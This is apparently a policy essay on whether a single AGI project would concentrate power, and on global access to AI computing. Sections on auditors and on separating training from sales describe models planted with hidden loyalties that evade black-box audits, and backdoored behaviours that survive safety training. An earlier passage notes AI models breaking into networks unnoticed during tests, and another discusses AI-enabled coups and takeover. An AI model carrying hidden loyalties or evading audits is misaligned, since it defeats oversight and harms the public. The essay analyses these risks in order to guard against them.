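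Hadshar and Davidson, in the Forethought note comparing one Western project with several, explain why a single project would concentrate power more than its size suggests. Competitors can expose each other's misconduct and safety faults. They also have to sell good models to keep their customers, whereas a sole developer could keep its best model for itself. Finally, the US president could work far more closely with the head of one project than with the heads of five, which would make the government and the project less independent of each other.

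The market might not produce a sole developer without a government's help. Hadshar and Davidson expect very expensive training runs to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If revenue is more than twice the cost, a second company can enter and still cover its costs. A company that spent the same share of its revenue on computing as Anthropic would need about $355 billion in annual revenue to support a trillion-dollar cluster, so a market of more than $710 billion a year could support two such companies. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, though a government that wanted a single project could change the law.

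Exclusive abilities also have to be strong enough to overpower a country. Some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during tests in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. This shows that AI can get into poorly monitored networks. Taking over a government would require much more, including a way to deal with people who refused to obey.

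### When a lead grows

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose a leader and a follower are on the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The numbers are invented.

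| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but six months of progress comes to mean much more.

Growth like this can't last, because experiments take time and chips have to come from factories. If no doubling could take less than three months, the leader's advantage would level off at four times. The follower might also copy the leader's methods or steal its model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by buying up scarce resources, such as rare minerals, chip materials and sites for power stations, before others realise their value. That would be hard to do unnoticed,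 and governments can cancel contracts and take back land, at least while they are stronger than the leader.

### A world government by accident

MacAskill takes the argument furthest in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), where he says the first project to build AGI might in practice become the world's government, even if nobody planned it.

MacAskill assumes that developers can make AGI follow their instructions. The project must then write those instructions, and its governing board would probably have the last word on what they mean and whether to change them. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. MacAskill imagines the board automating more than 99% of the economy, disarming other countries without bloodshed and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody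 could then force the board to share power, though it could still choose to.

The argument holds only if progress is too fast for other countries to respond in time, progress continues long enough to produce an enormous lead, and the project can achieve this without much outside help. MacAskill thinks current evidence can't rule out any of these conditions, which is much weaker than saying they are likely. A trillion-dollar cluster makes the last condition doubtful, since it needs new chips every few years and only a handful of companies can make them. That dependence is a safeguard, but it would disappear if AI helped the project build its own chip factories.

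MacAskill thinks a private company is the type of project least likely to end up governing the world, because its home government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model weights. A coalition that included all the chipmaking countries would be harder to pressure.

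MacAskill nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies. If a company did escape control, its AGI might obey its chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. In a coalition that escaped control, the other members could still oppose a government that turned authoritarian. Sharing control therefore makes tyranny inside the project less likely, but it weakens the countries outside. To reassure those countries, he would offer them large benefits and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

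He doesn't think including every country would improve matters much. Going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented a hundred million times, whereas going from a large coalition to all of humanity multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving people out. The nine founding countries in his plan have about 760 million inhabitants, so more than nine-tenths of humanity would have no vote over a body that might govern them.

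MacAskill also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Even in the countries most likely to join a coalition, 31% thought so.

### Dividing authority

The simplest safeguard is to require several people to approve dangerous uses of AI. For example, the project could split the key to the model weights among its founders, or require a second official to approve any military use.

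A rule that several people must approve a decision fails if one person controls all of them. In the United States, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. Requiring two officers therefore protects the country from a rogue officer but not from the president. An AI project would need some approvers whom its leader could not appoint or dismiss, and engineers who would refuse to bypass them.

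### Auditors and hidden loyalties

Auditors could check the AI for hidden loyalties and read the records of what insiders asked it to do. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that testers without inside access rarely detected loyalties that researchers had planted in models, but that checks of the training data reliably found the examples used to plant them.

Auditors would therefore need to see the training data as well as talk to the finished model. But the people with the strongest motive to hide a loyalty might also control the records, and could show auditors altered data. To prevent this, someone independent would have to record the data during training and check that the deployed model was the one trained on it. Having only one project would also leave fewer outside experts able to do this work.

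### Rules for the model

If AI replaces soldiers, developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone, including the project's leaders, stage a coup. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave, so users can complain when a model doesn't behave that way.

The public can learn little from published rules about models it can't use. Insiders might have a version without the usual restrictions, perhaps for legitimate safety tests. The governing board could also change the rules, so a leader who controlled it could change what the AI refused to do. Requiring public notice of every change would help if the project complied.

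It is also hard to write a good rule for how an AI should act in a constitutional crisis. If two people both claimed to have won an election, the AI would have to decide whose orders were lawful or refuse to obey either person. Refusing both would prevent the AI from helping with a coup, but a country whose army ran on AI would have no defence until the dispute was over.

### Equal access for courts and legislatures

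A government could give its legislature, courts and inspectors the same AI that the president uses. They could then use it to examine a complicated budget, find gaps in official records or plan a response to a power grab.

Giving the branches of government access to the project's AI wouldn't work as a check if the project gave them a weaker version. A model with a hidden loyalty would be worse, since it could mislead every branch at once while each believed its advice was independent. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but a single project with exclusive rights would make that impossible. Even with excellent AI, a court would still need someone to enforce its judgments.

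### Keeping the lead small

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting how far ahead a developer can get. The developer would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Outsiders would oversee how it trained and used AI.

If compute grew threefold a year and algorithms didn't improve, a tenfold gap would be about two years' growth. Better algorithms would shorten that time, because the limit counts effective compute. If AI made research much faster, the limit would still work, whereas a rule that let competitors have each model a year later would let the gap keep growing. Hadshar and Davidson think measures like these could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well.

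However, competitors would need enough chips to run the models they bought, and a trillion-dollar cluster might have taken most of the supply. Selling weights would also give thieves more copies to steal. A government that created a single project to keep dangerous AI secret would be unlikely to accept that risk.

### Separating training from sales

Davidson would also put strict limits on the central project, which would only train base models and test their safety. More than five private companies would compete to sell products based on its models. Close monitoring would stop the project from selling anything itself, lobbying, trying to influence public opinion or using its AI to make money elsewhere.

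The project's leaders would then have no sales revenue to spend on politics and could not charge customers monopoly prices. Competition would also give the public better and cheaper access than a sole seller would have reason to provide.

But one body would still control the base model, which every company would need. It could delay a new model for a company that criticised it, or give another company early access. It could also build a hidden loyalty into the base model, which every company might pass on to its customers. Further training might not remove it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them.

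The division of work also has a gap, because Davidson would let the project adapt its models into AI researchers for its own use. The project couldn't sell a chatbot, but it would keep the ability most likely to produce a runaway lead. To close the gap, a government could require outside approval for every use of these AI researchers, or give the work to a separate body. Either would slow the project, and a government racing China might refuse to do it.

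All these safeguards depend on someone being able to enforce them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and they have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough. Market rules inside a single project have the same weakness. A company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive, but a monopoly under rules that imitate a market can persuade the government to change those rules.

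### Private power today

Supporters of a public project can reply that AI power is already concentrated in companies, which face even fewer public checks, since voters can't remove a chief executive. MacAskill points out that company boards weren't designed to govern political power, and that the largest shareholders probably represent a small part of society. A government project would at least answer to courts, elected politicians and, eventually, voters.

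This is a strong argument against trusting one company with AGI, but a weaker one against having several, because they can expose each other's abuses and the government can regulate all of them. A government that owned the only project would be regulating itself, and military secrecy could keep judges and most legislators from learning what it was doing. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well governments supervise private companies now.

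### The 2026 accord

The main new American effort to supervise them is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives from six companies on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is supposed to have technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

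A useful public check would let someone the company didn't choose examine the evidence, and would impose consequences if they found a problem. The accord does neither. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord has no penalties and assigns no government agency to supervise it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies don't have to publish their audit results.

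The wording makes it even harder to hold them to anything. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Their one firm promise, which uses the word "will", is to meet regularly to set standards.

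The companies can also decide how much their auditors examine, a weakness Wheeler (2026) criticises in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a company that hires a firm for a narrow review and gets a favourable report. Customers might take the report as approval of the whole system, even if the firm had helped design the controls it reviewed. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI assessments and could gain from such rules, but her criticism is still sound.

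The administration has since added dates. On 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. The dates make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping the agreement, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

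Even a strict version of the accord might do little to prevent a power grab. It concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems unexpectedly. Its controls are meant to ensure that a model behaves as intended, but a model secretly built to obey a chief executive would be behaving as he intended. The commitments also apply only to the companies, and a president could misuse AI too. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties and check what executives had asked their models to do, but the accord doesn't require a company to allow either.

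## Who would get to use the computing?

The owners of a trillion-dollar cluster would decide who could use it. Outsiders would probably get access to finished models but little of the computing needed to build their own, as is already the case for most countries. Reserving a tenth of the cluster for outsiders would cost about $20 billion a year, more than the total public funding for Canada's AI computing strategy and the European Union's planned AI gigafactories combined.

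### The divide today

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing in March 2025 and China about 15%. Their sample covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they checked the country shares against other data and think the shares are broadly right. The last column below divides their totals by population.

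| Host | H100-equivalents in the sample | Per million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 850,000 | about 2,500 |
| European Union | 50,000 | about 110 |
| China | 110,000 | about 80 |

The American lead over China is nearly eightfold in this table but about fivefold in the percentages. The table counts 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it, while the percentages count 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chips in China seem to do relatively better.

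Companies also own a growing share of computing, while the share held by governments and universities has shrunk. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing in the sample in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. Over six years, those rates produce a 47-fold increase for public machines and a nearly 400-fold increase for company machines. Academics can rent from companies, but Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips can be too expensive for them, even for a short time.

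Most small users rent from public clouds, commercial services open to any paying customer. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked which Nvidia chips customers of six large American and Chinese providers could rent in October 2023, and where. They divided the world into three groups:

- **Compute North** countries host chips suited to training advanced models, meaning Nvidia's A100 (from 2020) or H100. Their data put 17 places in this group, counting Hong Kong separately.
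- **Compute South** countries host only older chips, more useful for running models than for training them. There were 13.
- **Compute Desert** countries host no AI chips in the public cloud. This group contains everyone else.

The names only loosely match geography and wealth. India was in the North and Switzerland in the South. Finland was in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, because the census left out scientific machines and private clusters. It also left out Google's own AI chips. The census counted cloud regions (groups of linked data centres near one city) but had no data on how many chips each one had, so China came out ahead of the United States, with 27 regions to 22. But eight of the nine regions that offered H100s were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

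A later census by the same researchers covered nine providers and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training. South Africa was the only African country on the list and Brazil the only South American one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had hosted older chips in 2023, so the researchers may have stopped counting those chips.

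### Hosting, owning and using

A country can have AI machines on its territory but little say over them. The later census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), examines how much AI computing a country hosts, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

South Africa hosts four regions with AI chips, three owned by American companies and one by a Chinese company, according to iAfrica. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reports. The EU hosts 27 regions, so American or Chinese companies own at least 21 of them.

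Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value is 56%. These shares may be too low because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. Where the operator is known, American companies run three-quarters of projects by value. The estimates are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

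The operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. It might make them keep records of who uses the chips, or cut off a customer. Another government that pays for a local data centre to escape foreign control may therefore get less independence than it expected.

The companies that own the machines are often not the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025:

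| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 1.0 million |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 0.6 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world's working total at roughly 16 million, so over 60% of AI computing went to other uses, such as serving cloud customers or running other AI products at Google and Meta. A trillion-dollar cluster would have about 28 million, more than the whole world had running then. If one project controlled it, the share of computing that serves everyone else, now large, could become much smaller.

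People also mean different things by "using the computing", such as asking a model questions or deciding what the next model will be. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and doing research, including training. At its end-of-year size, that split would give roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents to about a billion users and the same amount to a few thousand employees for research.

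### How outsiders get shut out

Suppliers ration computing when they run short. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Google had limited how much Meta and several other customers could use its Gemini models because it lacked the capacity they wanted. Meta told staff to use AI more sparingly and moved more work to its own model, Muse Spark. A customer of a single global project would have no rival model to switch to and, unlike Meta, would probably not have a large stock of chips.

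Merging all the developers would not end the rationing either. Google's researchers already fight over its chips, and co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to help projects he likes, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, it cut computing for one of his teams and he left for OpenAI, an option he would not have had if there were only a single project.

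Price shuts out more people than formal limits do. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract cost 60% more in 2026 than a year earlier. In the spring, the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to The Decoder. Contract terms can be harder to meet than the price. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, now requires smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. Cloud providers often ask for up to 30% upfront and sometimes a guarantor.

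A start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, for example, needed 120 chips for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $4.08 an hour, two months would cost about $720,000. A three-year contract at the same rate would cost nearly $13 million, with almost $4 million due at the start. (Long contracts usually have lower hourly rates, so this overstates the difference somewhat.)

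Suppliers also use their terms of service to exclude customers or uses. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by businesses based in places it doesn't serve, including China. Its limits on military use led to its dispute with the Pentagon. A private company set those limits, though many people would approve of them. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, but a university in Ghana that lost access would have no similar way to press the company.

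Export controls restrict access even for customers who can pay. The American rules also apply when Chinese companies rent machines in other countries, so moving large jobs to a foreign cloud doesn't avoid them. In the 2023 census, no cloud region in China offered the H100, and most relied on a 2017 chip that the controls didn't cover.

Finally, a developer can keep its strongest model to itself. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its newest model to roughly forty organisations in the spring of 2026, and gives both capacity and security as reasons. That September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It said the model was much more capable than anything it sold. The mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, worries that science will split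 into two tiers. The upper tier would be limited to people whom AI companies employ or choose, and nobody else could buy access at any price.

### Cheaper answers and open models

The first argument that concentration does little harm is that prices have fallen. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Computing was becoming more concentrated in companies throughout that period, but ordinary users got far more for their money.

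But newer models often use many more tokens, because they reason at length, run programs and check their own work. A better measure is what a completed task costs:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a simple model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success costs $0.25. A newer model might charge $2 per million but use a million tokens on a harder task and succeed half the time, so each success costs $4. The price per token has fallen by 80%, and the customer pays 16 times as much per task. (All of these numbers are invented.)

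People who think AI is getting cheaper look at the cost of the same task over time, while people who think it is getting more expensive look at the cost of what customers now ask for, and both can be right. A clinic that needs letters translated benefits from falling token prices. A laboratory competing with OpenAI's mathematicians needs the newest methods, which may use thousands of times as many tokens. ITPro has reported that 89% of enterprises had scaled back AI deployments over token costs, which suggests that heavy use is still expensive despite lower token prices.

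Open models are stronger counter-evidence. Their developers publish the weights, so nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded or change their terms. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That comparison covers only released models, so open models are further behind the ones companies use internally.

Running an open model still takes chips. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte of memory, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy requires at least 13 H100s, or about $325,000 of chips at $25,000 each. Most users can avoid that cost by paying a host for each token, and an advantage of open models over closed ones is that many hosts compete to offer them.

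A single project with exclusive rights would end much of this. If nobody outside it could train above a set limit, open models could improve only through better methods or whatever the project chose to publish. A three-month gap would grow, and the project would face less pressure to cut its prices.

Economies of scale also favour large clusters. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but one reading can serve many users, so a busy cluster produces answers more cheaply than many half-empty ones. However, a monopoly could keep the savings as profit. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that scale also helps to keep AI computing where it started. Early customers were mostly American, so providers built in the United States first, and the size of those sites then made it cheaper to expand them.

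### A tenth of the cluster

One remedy would be to reserve 10% of a trillion-dollar cluster for people outside the project. That would be 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. At the earlier figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, it would cost:

2.3 × $8.5 billion ≈ $20 billion a year

The owners might lose more than that. If they could earn $2.08 for every dollar of computing, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, they would give up about $41 billion of revenue a year.

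The reserve would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 60% more than OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. At the rate OpenAI served its users then, the reserve could serve about 3.2 billion people. It could instead provide 1,000 research groups with 2,800 H100-equivalents each. In 100 days, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, each group could do about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

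Existing programmes are much smaller. The last column shows how long each sum would pay for the reserve.

| Programme | Money | Would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI gigafactories, public share | up to €10 billion | about 7 months |
| Brazil's AI plan | $4 billion | 2½ months |
| Proposed UN fund for AI | $3 billion target | 8 weeks |
| Canada's AI computing strategy | C$2 billion over five years | under 4 weeks |
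| Five data centres in Africa | $500 million | 9 days |

The Canadian and EU figures come from Koukoulopoulos, and the Brazilian and African figures come from TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. The African project is private and led by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. The EU also hopes for at least €20 billion in other funding for its gigafactories. At Epoch AI's construction prices, the full €30 billion would buy a little over 0.9 gigawatts of IT power in total across as many as seven sites, which is less than Colossus 2 has today.

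The comparison is slightly unfair to the public programmes, because much of their money buys machines that the public will own, whereas someone who stopped paying for the reserve would have no machines.

### Who pays and who decides

The main remedies differ in who bears the cost and who chooses the users.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who decides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved computing time | The cluster's owners | An allocation panel | Owners can shrink the reserve when computing is scarce |
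| Profit shares | The project's shareholders | A formula in the treaty | Pays nothing until the project makes a profit |
| Price rules | The seller, or its other customers | A regulator | A low price doesn't create more computing |
| National public computing | Taxpayers | The national government | Poor countries can afford little |
| Regional pools | Several governments, often with companies | A joint body | Members compete to host the machines |
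| UN fund | Voluntary donors | A UN-appointed board | Donors can stop giving |

Reserved time is the most direct remedy, and scientists already share telescopes and supercomputers in a similar way. Koukoulopoulos wants publicly funded frontier AI, with a free basic service for every researcher and extra computing for those who apply with larger projects. He suggests that Canada and the EU build it together because both already spend public money on AI and computing. The public would own the system, so it wouldn't depend on an AI company's goodwill, but its builders would still have to buy the chips.

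A price cap would work poorly in a shortage. If a regulator had forced Google to sell Gemini to Meta at a lower price in June 2026, Google would still have lacked the capacity to serve every customer. The regulator would also need to set rules for who is served first.

National programmes give a government more control. India, for instance, subsidises computing for its own researchers and start-ups. But many countries can't build enough computing capacity to matter, and some buy "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon or OpenAI instead. Stanford HAI finds that these packages can give a country more control over its data and machines, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

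Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries work out where they depend on others, buy from several suppliers and insist on being able to switch. This is sensible advice in a competitive market, but with one global project there would be no other supplier of frontier AI. A country's bargaining power would have to come from something else, such as chip factories or access to its market.

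The UN proposals are still small and have no guaranteed funding. In September 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a global AI fund to help countries that lack computing, data and skills. In July 2025, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested starting with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions. He was still asking for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, spending the full $3 billion on building data centres would pay for about 80 megawatts of capacity.

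### Rights or favours

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives the most detail on what outsiders would get from a single project. Countries that stayed out but remained "in good standing" would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half according to population. They could also buy restricted access to some of the models and trade in AI products, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

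Suppose the project made a $100 billion profit in a year and paid it all out. If all 184 UN members other than the nine founders qualified and bought no shares, each would get $27 million plus about 67 cents per inhabitant. India would receive about $1 billion, or 70 cents a person, and Nigeria about $180 million, or 80 cents a person. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive $2,700 a person. For most of the world, the shares would become valuable only if profits reached trillions of dollars.

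These benefits may not amount to rights, because members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether an outside country was in good standing and could keep them. A country could lose its standing by training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, or by carrying out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The draft treaty doesn't define aggressive action, so a hostile majority might stretch the term to cover a serious trade dispute.

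In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) draws a test from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership and let most users help change the rules. They also had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with the offence, and a cheap way to settle disputes.

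MacAskill's plan does fairly well on membership, since it defines which outsiders count as being in good standing and how the reserved shares are divided. It does badly on most other points. Only countries that contribute more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so countries that only received reserved shares would have no seat. A country that lost its good standing would be excluded from all AI-related trade, with no smaller penalty for a smaller offence. The draft has no court or arbitrator to hear an appeal.

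Outsiders would also find it hard to leave and build their own system. The draft lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members but not for non-members. A non-member country could spend its share of the profits on these chips only if the members allowed the sale.

The treaty could turn more of these favours into rights without giving outsiders control of the project. It could set the reserve as a percentage of all computing, so that the reserve grew with the cluster, and have an independent panel allocate it. A country accused of breaking the rules could keep basic services, such as medical and educational AI, until an arbitrator had decided the case. These terms would not physically stop the operators from disconnecting users, but they would make a breach easier for the other members to recognise and punish.

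### Access and misuse

Wider access makes AI more useful to outsiders but gives more people the chance to misuse it. The added risk depends on the kind of access. A user who can only ask questions has to get past the model's safeguards each time they try to misuse it. A user with the weights can remove the safeguards through further training, and a user with enough raw computing can build a model that never had any.

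A 10% reserve could therefore undermine the project's own rules. Its 2.8 million H100-equivalents would reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five days if they were all used for a single training run. If 1,000 groups shared the reserve equally, each would need more than 14 years to reach the limit. The allocation panel could prevent outsiders from training frontier models by keeping each share small and checking that groups didn't combine their shares.

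Limiting users to small shares of the computing wouldn't prevent every kind of misuse, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only an existing model and a few chips. The usual precautions, checking customers' identities and monitoring what they ask, conflict with honest users' wish for privacy. Koukoulopoulos asks for strong guarantees that prompts and unpublished ideas will stay private, partly because mathematicians fear that AI companies' systems could reproduce their unfinished work. Anyone able to spot a weapons project in a user's prompts could also read an unpublished proof. As a compromise, a body outside the project could run the monitoring and open a user's records only after an automatic warning.

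Security can also be an excuse for restricting access. A developer that keeps its best model from competitors may be preventing attacks, protecting its profits or saving scarce chips, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Forty organisations with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair their own systems first, while a hospital in a poorer country may remain exposed to the same flaws. If the project had to justify withholding a model to an independent reviewer, and reapply every few months, it could still withhold a dangerous model but would find it harder to withhold one just because exclusivity was profitable.
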